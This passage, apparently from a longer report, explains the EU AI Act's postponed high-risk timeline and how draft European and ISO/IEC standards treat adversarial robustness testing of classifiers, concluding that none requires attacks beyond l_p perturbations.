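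As of December 2026, these obligations do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The marketplace classifier in the example would probably not count as high-risk.

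The details will come largely from European standards. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, these standards are meant to give companies a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators presume that a company that follows them has met the legal requirements they cover.

The standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, prEN 18282, is still a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Its outline includes adversarial testing, with separate headings for identifying relevant attacks, stating what the attacker knows and setting acceptance criteria, which match several steps of the procedure above. The draft states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It lets providers replace techniques that are not reasonably attainable with other measures if they justify the choice in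 their documentation.

The draft defines an adversarial example more narrowly than the Act does, as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected one. A photograph with a large, obvious colour shift might not qualify, but it could still fall under the draft's definition of model evasion, which covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. Neither the definitions nor the outline requires attacks beyond l_p balls. The public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), its catalogue entry at the German standards body DIN.

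A companion standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is further behind, with DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listing a draft for January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a separate Part 4, so the division of topics may still be changing.

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks:

- Part 1, from ISO (2021), is a technical report that gives an overview of the methods.
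- Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.
- Part 3, the 2025 draft, covers statistical tests. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO's project data.

Part 3 comes closest to requiring structured tests. Organisations must specify the changes their system should withstand, then test each one separately where possible and in meaningful combinations. The draft's examples include rotations, weather and changes in lighting. But an organisation could meet these requirements with random rotations or ordinary bad weather, and Kang and colleagues' benchmark showed that random settings are much easier to withstand than optimised ones.

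Part 3 has only a short clause on adversarial robustness. It says organisations "can" measure the error rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, and it lists PGD and the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method among the possible attacks. In standards, "can" expresses a possibility and requirements use "shall", so the clause requires neither l_p nor structured attacks.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, lists more varied attacks. It includes spatial transformations, rotation and translation, and the Shadow Attack, alongside l_p methods such as Square Attack. An evaluator could use it to start a list of attack families, but technical reports of this kind are only informative, so evaluators don't have to run any of the attacks.

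The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy of attacks and defences, NIST AI 100-2, in 2025. It gives evaluators a shared vocabulary, and following it is voluntary.

The published requirements in these documents do not include testing a classifier against attacks beyond l_p balls. A buyer who wants such tests will have to write a contract that specifies the attack families and budgets and requires the developer to report union accuracy.
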